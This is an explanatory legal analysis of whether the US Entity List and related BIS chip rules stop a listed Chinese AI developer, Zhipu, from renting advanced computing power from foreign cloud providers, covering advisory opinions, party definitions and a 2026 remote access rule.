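# Does the US Entity List Stop a Company From Renting the Chips It Cannot Buy?

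## The Entity List, controlled chips and rented computing

The Entity List is a register of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Each entry states which US-controlled goods, software and technology nobody may send to the listed party without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the list in February 1997. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). According to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), the list was first meant to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS has since widened the grounds for listing to include other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and the list now includes Chinese developers of artificial intelligence.

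One of them is Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai and builds large language models. BIS listed it in January 2025. Since then, anyone who wants to send Zhipu a server full of Nvidia processors has needed a licence, and BIS starts from the presumption that it will refuse. But a Malaysian company could own the same server, keep it in a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to Zhipu over the internet. BIS had treated that kind of rental as a service since 2009, and the Entity List does not cover services. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described an earlier case, that of iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice recognition company on the US blacklist since 2019. It could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could rent access to them through cloud providers.

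As of December 2026, being on the Entity List still does not by itself stop a company from renting chips, but a separate rule now restricts much of this renting. Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule covers Zhipu because its headquarters are in Beijing, and would cover it even if BIS had never listed it.

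### What the rules control, and who decides on a listing

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mostly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR govern the movement of items, which can be commodities, software or technology. "Technology" here means the technical information needed to develop, make or use a product. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, as when one Malaysian firm hands a server to another.

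The EAR apply to items well beyond the US border. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024) lists four categories they cover: everything of US origin, everything that leaves the United States, foreign products with American content above a threshold (generally 25 percent), and certain foreign products that are the "direct product" of American technology or production equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore be subject to the EAR without ever having been in the United States.

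The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments have seats, and Treasury joins where appropriate. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice that added Zhipu, the committee can add an entry by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others disagree.

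The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organisation need not have broken any export rule, and its conduct need not have involved American items. BIS does not have to seek public comment before listing an organisation. A listed party can ask for removal in writing, and the committee then has 30 days to review the request, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime.

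### Zhipu's entry

The January 2025 notice added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. Its one-sentence explanation was that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Tencent-Backed AI Startup as Tech Curbs Deepen* (2025) reported Zhipu's reply that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business.

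The entry gives the legal name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with two aliases and a street address. The licence requirement is "for all items subject to the EAR", which is the broadest possible; some other entries cover only certain items. The review policy is a presumption of denial.

Under section 744.11 of the EAR, suppliers need a licence from BIS to export, reexport or transfer any item subject to the EAR when a listed party is "a party to the transaction", to the extent that the party's entry specifies. Such parties include the purchaser, an intermediate consignee such as a forwarding agent, the ultimate consignee and the end user. The requirement therefore applies whether Zhipu buys a server for somebody else or somebody else buys one for Zhipu to take and use. The usual licence exceptions are unavailable unless the entry allows them. BIS can also write to an individual supplier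 to require a licence for a customer that it suspects of acting as a front.

An entry as broad as Zhipu's extends the licence requirement to products of no strategic interest. BIS's *Entity List* page gives the example of an item in EAR99, the residual class for products that are subject to the EAR but too ordinary for BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods. A supplier might be able to send such a product to any other buyer in Beijing without a licence, but would need one to send it to Zhipu.

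Section 744.11 covers a very wide range of items, but it has two conditions that matter for renting. An item must be exported, reexported or transferred in-country, as the EAR define those terms, and a listed entity must be a party to the transaction.

Some entries also have a footnote number, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods. In October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries with footnote 4. As a result, foundries making their chips needed a BIS licence before sending the designers the finished product, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Footnote 5 similarly covers certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment, and footnotes 1 and 3 apply to other groups of listed parties. All four footnotes concern foreign-produced items, and none adds services. Zhipu's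 entry has no footnote, but this makes little difference to its chances of buying Nvidia hardware because the advanced chip rules have their own foreign-product provision.

### A control on names and a control on headquarters

Those chip rules are separate from the Entity List. BIS introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the aim as restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies for modernising its military. The rules already limited Zhipu's access to advanced hardware before BIS added the company to the Entity List.

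The chip rules apply to specific products. Control number 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, which BIS identifies by total performance or performance density. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. Control number 4A090 covers computers and servers that contain such chips, and related ".z" entries cover other equipment that contains them.

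Whether a shipment of these controlled chips and servers needs a licence depends partly on its destination. China has been a restricted destination from the start. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, and set a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

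Whether a licence is needed also depends on the customer's parent. Since 17 November 2023 BIS has required a licence to send controlled chips and servers anywhere outside the United States if the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Such a customer is a covered company. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's label for countries under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) counted 23 of them in October 2023, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. An order from a Chinese group's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore still needs a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the requirement in May 2026, after exporters had asked whether it was still in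 force.

The two regimes overlap for Zhipu, but a customer can fall under either one alone.

| Customer for a controlled server | On the Entity List? | Covered company? | Ground for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, in Beijing | Yes | Yes | Both |
| A Shanghai start-up that BIS has not listed | No | Yes | Chip rules only |
| An Indian uranium enrichment plant on the list | Yes | No | Entity List only |
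| An unlisted French company buying for its own use in Paris | No | No | Neither |

The notice that added Zhipu to the Entity List removed three Indian nuclear organisations but kept India's enrichment and reprocessing facilities, its heavy water plants and its reactors outside international safeguards on the list. The remote access rule also uses the headquarters test, and India is not in Country Group D:5, so the rule does not apply to those facilities even though they are listed. It does apply to Zhipu's unlisted Chinese competitors.

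Where both regimes apply, the listing can still decide the outcome. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. An unlisted Chinese buyer may now get a licence for such a chip, but Zhipu's application would also face the presumption of denial in its Entity List entry. BIS reviews an application under every policy that applies and refuses it if any one of them requires refusal.

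### Why a Treasury blacklist would be different

The US Treasury's main sanctions list comes close to ending all dealings with those on it, so readers who know the US mainly through its sanctions may expect any blacklist to do the same. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps this list, called the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Sanctions programmes differ, but many freeze a listed person's property if it is in the United States or held by Americans. The eCFR's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), which deal with human rights abuse and corruption, are a typical example. They forbid providing "funds, goods, or services" to a blocked person or for that person's benefit.

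That regime covers rented computing because it prohibits providing services to blocked persons. An American cloud company that let a blocked person use its processors would be providing a service, even if no hardware changed hands. A foreign provider also has reason for caution, because Treasury can block a foreign company for giving a blocked person material support, which under the regulations includes services.

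By contrast, BIS says a US company may have some dealings with a party on its Entity List, though it treats any such transaction as a red flag and advises caution. The list does not itself prohibit buying goods from a listed party or wiring it money. BIS also warns that some services outside the EAR may violate other agencies' sanctions. Certain organisations are on both the Entity List and Treasury's list, and Treasury's prohibition applies to them even where the Entity List does not prohibit a transaction.

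The two lists also treat subsidiaries differently. Treasury blocks any entity that is at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons, whether or not Treasury has named it. A BIS listing has traditionally covered only the listed legal entity, including its branch offices but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS adopted its own 50 percent test, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025, then suspended it that November as part of a trade truce with China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the latest extension. For now, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary can buy ordinary American goods for itself, provided it is not acting as a front. The chip rules still cover the subsidiary if its parent is Chinese.

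### What renting a chip involves

In rented computing, also called infrastructure as a service, a provider buys servers and keeps them in a data centre. The customer signs a contract to use a number of processors for a period that may be hours or years. It then connects over a network and uploads its data and a program, which the provider's machines run. The customer receives the output, which for AI training is the model's numerical parameters and the records of the training run. The customer never possesses the chips and may be thousands of kilometres away from them.

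*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Tan notes that some uses, such as autonomous weapons, still require the physical chip, but that remote access is more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis. For an AI developer, renting is therefore close to a full substitute for buying. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access to overseas computing accounts for 24 percent of China's AI computing resources. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reported this estimate and gave a figure of 22 percent for smuggled Nvidia chips.

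In May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal", even from data centres inside the United States. That now looks too strong for the largest foreign deals. BIS said in November that an existing chip rule had always required a licence to ship controlled hardware on behalf of a covered company. One of its examples was a covered company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Not all exporters had read the rule that way, and Holland & Knight put the word "clarification" in quotation marks.

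Limits on renting may have worried Zhipu more than the listing did. The company publicly played down the listing in January 2025. In November 2026, a person familiar with its plans told Reuters that the new computing restrictions could delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The evidence is thin because companies have an incentive to play down a blacklisting, and the same report attributes part of the delay to American safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

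A rental of computing power falls outside section 744.11 only if the customer receives no item of any kind, physical or intangible, which is how BIS described the supply of computing power in 2009. Intangible items matter because the EAR also cover software and technology, and releasing controlled source code to a foreign national can count as an export even when both people are in the United States. In a co-location deal, by contrast, the customer puts its own servers in somebody else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. If Zhipu did that in Malaysia, it would be the purchaser and end user of the servers, and section 744.11 would apply in full.

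## Why US export rules have treated renting computing power as a service

Whether a listed company can rent chips depends on what, if anything, the provider sends it. BIS (2009) dealt with that question in an advisory opinion, which is a letter telling one applicant how the EAR apply to the facts that applicant has described. The argument that follows from the letter has four steps:

1. The EAR require licences for movements of items.
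2. A provider of computing power sends its customer no commodity, no software and no technology.
3. The service of providing computing power is therefore not subject to the EAR.
4. A licence requirement for "items subject to the EAR", such as the one in Zhipu's entry, therefore has nothing to attach to, whoever the customer is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said only that providing computing power as a service is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The conclusion that the Entity List's license requirements therefore don't cover it is an inference from the wording of section 744.11.

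### What the EAR count as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Shipping a server to Berlin is an export, and so is emailing a controlled design file there. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. Export lawyers call this a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing object code, the compiled form in which most software runs, is not a deemed export.

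The definition requires something to move, with one exception for spacecraft. If somebody in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to a foreign party, that is an export even if nothing crosses a border, as when a satellite is already in orbit. BIS has written no such clause for computers, so an American company that gives a customer in Beijing complete control of a server in Virginia has not exported the server.

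This wording is newer than the 2009 opinion, but the older text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also defined an export as an actual shipment or transmission of items, or a release of technology or software to a foreign national in the United States. BIS rewrote the definitions two years later, partly to update how the controls apply to technology and software that people send or store through cloud computing. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) again described items as commodities, software and technology, and the revised definition of an export still leaves out services.

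The EAR do, however, license more than movements of items. The 2014 text referred to an "item or activity" being subject to the EAR, and section 744.6 requires Americans to get a licence for certain services connected with weapons and military intelligence. Other US regimes control services much more widely. The State Department's arms rules cover "defense services" as well as defence articles, as Learn Export Compliance's *When Is an Export Not an Export* explains. Treasury's Iran rules go further still. Under eCFR's *§ 560.410 Provision of services*, the prohibition covers services performed in the United States, or by a US person abroad, if the recipient is in Iran or the benefit is received there. BIS could have put a similar general clause in the EAR (whether the present statute would support one is a separate question), but it built them around items.

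### The 2009 opinion

The applicant, whose name BIS has not published, wrote in October 2008 about companies that sold customers computing capacity for storing data or running programs. It described grid computing, in which a customer's application ran on a loose group of computers that might be of different kinds and far apart, and cloud computing, in which the machines were more closely interconnected. Customers had to download software to get access, but this was generally open source, and they needed no special expertise. The provider could not see which application a customer was running. In a follow-up email, the applicant added that the software looked for free machines as it ran, so nobody could tell whether a given user was on a given system.

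BIS answered that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". But it added that if the provider also sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, that is an export. The EAR also apply to manuals, instructions or consulting that show the customer how to use the service, unless the information is publicly available. A National Law Review article on cloud compliance likewise warns that user instructions or consulting can be subject to the EAR even when the underlying service is not.

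These extras matter more for a listed party than for most customers, because an entry as broad as Zhipu's covers even EAR99 manuals and programs. Under BIS's reasoning, a provider that rented Zhipu a thousand processors and emailed it an unpublished American set-up guide would need a licence only for the guide.

BIS also considered who exports the results when a customer abroad runs a program on servers in the United States. It said the provider is generally not the exporter. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control the sending of an item abroad. That authority belongs to a "principal party in interest", the party that gets the primary benefit of the transaction. A customer retrieving its own results gets that benefit, but a customer abroad cannot be the exporter because it is not in the United States. BIS made an exception for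 a provider acting as the foreign customer's agent, but otherwise did not name an exporter.

The weakest part of the claim that the provider sends nothing is that its machines do transmit something to the customer. The answer from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on treating the customer as the sender. Nixon Peabody, a US law firm, considered a case in which an American company puts controlled technical data on an American cloud and somebody in India downloads it. The firm concluded that the government would probably hold the American company responsible. If the cloud customer is in Beijing, there is no American customer to hold responsible.

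AI training produces a model's weights, which may not be a controlled item. In 2016 BIS added a note to the EAR that excludes from the regulations any information that does not meet their definition of "technology". The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control number, 4E091, for certain model weights, but BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. The November 2026 rule removed the number, according to Holland & Knight.

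The applicant's last question was whether a provider must ask about a customer's nationality. BIS said no, because the service is not subject to the EAR. A provider that knows a user will be involved in certain missile work must consider the user's location, but not the user's citizenship. The restriction applied to missile activities in or by particular countries and did not cover their nationals in other countries.

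The applicant asked only whether a provider must ask about nationality, not whether it must check names against the Entity List. BIS's reasoning, that the EAR do not apply to the service, would cover both. However, DeButts (2014), summarising the cloud opinions for technology lawyers, noted that a provider need not police what happens on its servers but is still responsible for what it knows. That knowledge matters most under section 744.6.

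### Services that do need a licence

Section 744.6 restricts the activities of "U.S. persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. In 2009 it required them to get a licence before performing any contract, service or employment that they knew would "directly assist" missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS told the applicant that this applied to grid and cloud computing, even though the EAR did not otherwise cover the service. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a provider that could not see its customers' applications would seldom have had even that awareness.

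BIS has since made the section much broader. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as in force in August 2026, requires a US person to have a licence to "support" the listed activities. Support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" those activities, which is a much lower bar than direct assistance. The activities now include nuclear explosive devices and plants for making chemical weapons precursors, as well as any military-intelligence end use or end user in China, Russia and several other countries. BCLP, another law firm, pointed out that the military-intelligence restriction adds to a separate restriction on sending items to the same users.

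BIS can also notify a US person, individually or through a published notice, that an activity needs a licence because it could amount to such support. A person who already has the relevant knowledge must comply even without a notice. BIS reviews applications to provide services to military-intelligence users under a presumption of denial.

An American cloud company that knew Zhipu was training a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would need a licence for the rental itself, whether or not Zhipu was on the Entity List. The listing alone would not establish that knowledge, because BIS listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation, which a company can do without working for military intelligence. The section would not cover a Malaysian provider with no Americans involved, even if the provider knew what the model was for.

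BIS has used the same section to control services in the semiconductor industry. US persons need a licence to service certain equipment for advanced chip factories in China, even where the equipment itself is not subject to the EAR. BIS could have written a similar provision for rented computing. When it asked for views after its October 2023 chip rule, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, responded with *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*. CSET advised against restricting American providers, but concluded that if BIS wanted to do so with its current powers, it "would need to rely on existing and new 'U.S. persons' controls". CSET evidently did not think the ordinary rules on items already covered rentals.

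### Foreign staff and software that stays in the cloud

BIS addressed cloud computing again in January 2011, when a provider asked about its foreign IT staff. Network administrators can sometimes see the data customers store, and some of that data may be controlled technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is normally a deemed export. BIS replied that the provider was not an exporter, so it would not be making a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitored customers' data.

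This was a poor argument, as the lawyer Clif Burns pointed out within weeks. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011), he objected that somebody who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even if they are not an exporter. The deemed export rule exists to cover people who have not shipped anything abroad. BIS also did not say who was responsible for the disclosure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reasoned that only the customer was left, since BIS had excused the provider and the administrator could not export to himself. But the customer usually doesn't know where the servers are or the nationalities of the people running them.

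The 2011 opinion has little direct bearing on chip rentals because it concerned the customer's controlled data, not access to processors. Its weakness also does not undermine BIS's 2009 decision that the provider of computing power sends the user nothing, because that decision does not depend on who can read the customer's files.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is more useful. It dealt with online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's servers instead of downloading it. BIS said that nobody exports software in this arrangement, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. The same reasoning covers much of the software on a rented AI server today, since drivers and libraries are usually installed before the customer connects and stay on the machine. BIS added that there "may be export of technology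 in this context" but did not say when.

The applicant had also asked about a class of encryption software that BIS restricts for government customers in many countries. BIS found no basis for requiring a licence if those governments used the software on a server in the United States, because they never received the software itself. This is the closest the three opinions come to the Entity List, since the restriction, like a listing, depended on who the customer was.

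BIS also applied this reasoning to servers abroad. Under a licence exception, a company could send such software to a non-government customer in most countries to set up a cloud service there, and government users who then accessed the program would not cause a reexport. This matters because the 2009 opinion is less clear about foreign servers. Hogan Lovells read it as covering a provider with resources in the United States and a user abroad, but Zhipu's most likely provider is in Malaysia or somewhere similar.

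The 2014 opinion did not repeat BIS's 2009 reminder about Treasury's rules. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised the omission because an American provider with a user in Iran would still be breaking those rules.

### How much the opinions settle

The industry has used a 2009 BIS advisory opinion as a general rule for cloud computing, but BIS did not write it as one. BIS told the applicant that obligations might be different if the facts differed from those in the letter. The opinion is therefore a weak basis for a market in which a single rental can be worth more than a billion dollars.

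None of the three applicants asked about the Entity List. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three cloud opinions in May 2026, and the only title there that mentions a listed entity is that of a 2019 opinion about setting technical standards. So no published opinion states that a provider may rent computing power to a listed party, and that permission still has to be inferred from section 744.11.

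BIS's later conduct mostly supports that reading. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that BIS put no restrictions on providers of infrastructure as a service in its October 2023 chip rule and asked for comments on whether to regulate them. BIS would have had less reason to ask if it thought existing rules already covered ordinary rentals.

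BIS took a different position in November 2026, when it claimed that the same rule had always restricted hardware shipped for a covered company that is its main remote user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) was scathing about this claim, noting that the 2023 text restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but never expressly said that this included delivering the chips' computing power as a service. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because BIS could leave cloud providers' services unrestricted while still controlling shipments of their servers. But a company reading the 2023 rule alongside the 2009 opinion had good reason to think that it could rent computing power.

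The remote access rule has not withdrawn the 2009 opinion. WilmerHale described the rule as a "significant exception" to widely cited guidance on cloud computing in general, and the exception applies to advanced chips and covered companies. The opinion's reasoning is still the best guide to BIS's view of an ordinary web server, or of a listed Indian nuclear plant that rents processors.

### A long lease of known machines

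The customers in the 2009 opinion shared a pool of machines, and nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. A large AI contract can instead reserve specific machines for one customer. Suppose Zhipu rents 500 identified servers in a Malaysian data centre for three years, with exclusive use, and its engineers administer them from Beijing. The provider knows who the customer is and which machines it has, and after months of negotiation it probably has a good idea of what they are for.

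There is a reasonable case that the opinion does not cover giving Zhipu exclusive use of particular machines for three years. The facts differ from those in the letter, and BIS warned that such differences could matter. BIS also took the word "service" from the applicant, saying only that it did not contest the description on the information it had. Zhipu's arrangement is closer to hiring equipment than to buying a service, because Zhipu would have nearly everything an owner has except possession and the right to sell.

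Against this, BIS's reason in 2009 was that the provider transmits no item to the user, which is equally true of renting one processor for an hour and 500 servers for three years. BIS did base one of its answers, about an access condition attached to some exported computers, on the fact that nobody could tell the users apart, but it did not rely on that fact when it said that the service was not subject to the EAR. Similarly, BIS held in its 2014 opinion that customers had not received the program, even though they could use all its features and functions. This reply seems right about whether the provider has exported anything.

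If the 500 servers were in Virginia, it would probably be enough, because the machines would never have left the United States and a transfer (in-country) can happen only within a foreign country. The answer is less certain in Malaysia, because the servers have already been exported and a change of end user there can be a transfer (in-country) even if nobody ships or transmits anything. BIS did not discuss that term in its 2009 or 2014 opinion. But in November 2026 it gave the example of a covered company that used most of a data centre, and called that company the "exclusive or primary" remote end user. BIS was interpreting a chip rule, not section 744.11, but it is hard to see why a company that counts as a server's end user under one section could not be its end user under the other.

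## When a listed company is a party to a cloud transaction

Whether Zhipu could be the end user of 500 servers it rents in Malaysia depends on a definition BIS wrote for licence applications. Section 744.11 takes its list of parties from section 748.5, which sets out the company to name in each box of the application form. BIS repeats the definitions in part 772, the glossary for the whole EAR, so they matter beyond the form. But they describe sales and deliveries, and BIS did not say how they apply to a company that rents a machine in someone else's building.

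### The conditions for a licence

Section 744.11 applies only when an item moves and a listed party is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, a company in one of those roles also counts as a listed party if it uses an address that BIS has listed as a high diversion risk, even if BIS has not listed the company by name.

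The four roles fit a customer who rents servers badly:

| Role | Who fills it under section 748.5 | Does a customer renting servers fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | The person abroad who enters into the transaction to buy the item | Not if the provider buys for itself |
| Intermediate consignee | An agent who takes possession in order to deliver the item to somebody else | No |
| Ultimate consignee | The principal party abroad who receives the item | Not if the provider receives it for itself |
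| End user | The person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item | Open to argument |

BIS (2020) amended section 744.11 to clarify that the license requirement applies when a listed entity is a purchaser or intermediate consignee, and explained that it intended the requirement to apply whatever role the entity played. The amendment covers a listed company that buys through somebody else or handles goods on their way to another buyer, but not a company that has none of the four roles. The only role a cloud customer might plausibly have is end user.

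### What makes someone the end user of a chip

Zhipu would certainly use the 500 servers, but whether it would receive them depends on which company counts as the end user: the one that possesses a chip, the one that controls it or the one that benefits from its output.

Possession fits the wording best. A company that never takes delivery of a server has not received it in the ordinary sense, and the definition requires the end user to receive the item as well as use it. This reading also fits BIS's opinions on cloud computing, which depended on the customer getting no item. It must include possession through an agent, or Zhipu could avoid the rule by having its own servers delivered to a warehouse. But a provider that buys servers for its business and rents them to one customer after another does not hold them as anyone's agent.

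The possession reading awkwardly makes the Malaysian provider the end user of machines that run only Zhipu's programs. The word "ultimately" suggests that BIS wanted exporters to look past the first recipient to the company that would use the item. On the control reading, that company is Zhipu, because its engineers would choose the software and hold the administrator passwords, while the provider would keep the machines powered and cool.

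BIS's own language is the best evidence for control. In its November 2026 example, the "exclusive or primary" remote end user uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing but never possesses the chips. BIS therefore either read "receives" very loosely or used a term from its glossary in a different sense.

One good reason to doubt that this usage carries over to section 744.11 is that BIS was giving an example of when hardware goes abroad "for" a covered company, and section 744.11 has no such wording. If somebody else buys a server for a company's benefit, the company has none of the four roles unless it also receives the server or is the real buyer.

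Liability is another problem for the control reading. Section 744.11 does not require the supplier to know about the arrangement, so if control were enough, a server maker could break the rule by unknowingly shipping to a Malaysian provider that had already promised the machines to Zhipu. BIS did make knowledge a condition in the new section 744.24, which is specifically about remote customers. According to the National Law Review, that section applies only if the hardware supplier has knowledge of the data centre's relevant customers.

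BIS's January 2026 policy on exports of H200-class chips to China is evidence for both sides. To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant must show that the ultimate consignee will screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. The Federal Register text gives "prohibited part 744 parties" as an example, and part 744 contains the Entity List, so BIS evidently does not want listed companies using these chips remotely. But the text separately requires that end-user controls not prohibit the transaction. If remote use already made a listed company an end user, BIS would have had less need to add the remote-access condition.

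On the broadest reading, the end user is whoever benefits from the chip's output. BIS restricts these chips because of what people can do with the results, and a model that a contractor trained for Zhipu could be as useful to Zhipu as one it trained itself. The remote access rule adopts this approach. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts direct or indirect access to computing power "to or for" a covered company. But BIS did not use those words in section 744.11, which counts against reading the same idea into that section. A benefit test also has no natural limit, since anybody who checks a weather forecast benefits from the supercomputer that produced it.

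Section 744.11 as it stands is best read as covering possession, including possession through an agent. BIS could still plausibly interpret it as also covering control of machines reserved for one customer, and a cautious provider would now plan for that.

### From a shared pool to a listed provider

The table below applies section 744.11 to seven arrangements. Unless otherwise noted, the provider and its servers are in Malaysia, the servers are subject to the EAR, and the customer is Zhipu. The table leaves out the chip rules and the remote access rule, either of which might still require a licence because Zhipu is Chinese.

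| Arrangement | Does somebody export or transfer an item? | Does a listed party have one of the four roles? | Licence under section 744.11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu uses a pool of servers shared with other customers | Not to Zhipu | No | No |
| Zhipu leases identified servers for three years | Only if the lease makes Zhipu the end user | Only on the control or benefit reading | Probably not |
| Zhipu buys a server and keeps it in the provider's building | Yes | Yes, purchaser and end user | Yes |
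| The provider buys servers at Zhipu's request | Yes, to the provider | Yes if the provider is Zhipu's agent, otherwise doubtful | Depends on the contract |
| The provider sends Zhipu client software or unpublished technical help | Yes, if it is subject to the EAR | Yes, ultimate consignee and end user | Yes, for the software or help |
| Zhipu uses an AI model through an interface | Normally not | No | Normally not |
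| The provider is itself listed | Yes, when it obtains hardware | Yes, the provider | Yes, whoever its customers are |

**Shared and reserved servers.** BIS's 50 percent example turns on a customer's share of capacity, not on whether its servers are shared or reserved. If Zhipu reserved 500 of a data centre's 5,000 servers, it would be the only user of those servers but not the centre's primary user, because it would have only a tenth of the capacity. A customer with 60 percent of a shared pool would be the primary user, even though it had no server to itself.

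Section 744.11 applies to items, so it is most naturally applied server by server. On the control reading, Zhipu's provider might then need a licence for one server reserved for Zhipu, but not for most of the servers in a large shared pool. That would be a strange way to restrict AI training, where the amount of computing matters much more than who else uses the machines.

The terms of a lease could also change the answer. If Zhipu could have the servers delivered at the end, or buy them for a token sum, it would look like a purchaser paying in instalments. If the provider can swap machines and takes them all back when Zhipu stops paying, the provider has a stronger case that it is the end user and is selling a service.

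The date of the contract affects who would need the licence. If Zhipu signs before the servers leave the United States, the control reading would make it the end user of the original export, and the exporter would need a licence. If Zhipu signs a year later, only a transfer (in-country) could trigger the licence requirement, and the provider would be responsible for meeting it. WilmerHale notes that BIS treats a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one as such a transfer, so waiting until the servers were installed would not necessarily protect the provider.

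If Zhipu owns a server housed in someone else's building, the seller of the server needs the licence, not the building's owner, who exports nothing. If Zhipu lawfully bought the server before January 2025, its later listing did not make that purchase unlawful. But anyone who now sends Zhipu a replacement part or an unpublished software update that is subject to the EAR needs a licence.

**Servers bought at Zhipu's request.** Suppose Zhipu signs a five-year contract and the provider orders 1,000 servers to fulfil it. If the provider pays for the servers, owns them and can rent them to others when the contract ends, it is the purchaser and ultimate consignee. If Zhipu pays for the servers and the provider holds them on its behalf, Zhipu is the purchaser and the provider is an agent. Many contracts might fall in between, for example if Zhipu pays several years' rent in advance and the provider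 uses the money to buy the servers.

BIS can act without deciding which description is right. It can notify the server supplier that a licence is required because there is an unacceptable risk that the provider is a front for Zhipu or "is otherwise assisting that listed entity in circumventing" its licence requirement. A genuine cloud company with many customers could fall under the second ground. It might object that helping Zhipu do something lawful is not circumvention, but that again depends on whether renting is lawful. Either way, the notice covers exports, reexports and transfers of items, so it could stop new deliveries but would not by itself end the rental of servers already in place.

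**Software and technical help.** Software supplied with a cloud service could need a licence, as could an unpublished set-up guide. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS's lenient view of software used remotely applies only if the user cannot download it and receives no code, software licence key or controlled technology. Providers could easily overlook the licence key because it may be only a line of text in an email.

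Technical support carries a similar risk. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) warns that a support ticket, a shared screen or a video call can release controlled technology. The State Department's $51 million settlement with Boeing in 2024 partly concerned foreign staff and contractors who downloaded technical data from a digital repository. That case fell under the stricter rules for arms exports, but the EAR also treat access by a foreign person as a possible release.

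None of this is likely to prevent a rental, because a provider can limit itself to published manuals and software that stays on its servers. The main danger is that an engineer trying to help will send Zhipu something without checking.

**AI models.** When Zhipu sends prompts to a model and gets text back, it receives neither the model nor the chips. It would receive something subject to the EAR if an answer contained unpublished technology that the EAR covers. Downloading the model would raise a separate question, because Zhipu would then have a copy of the software or weights.

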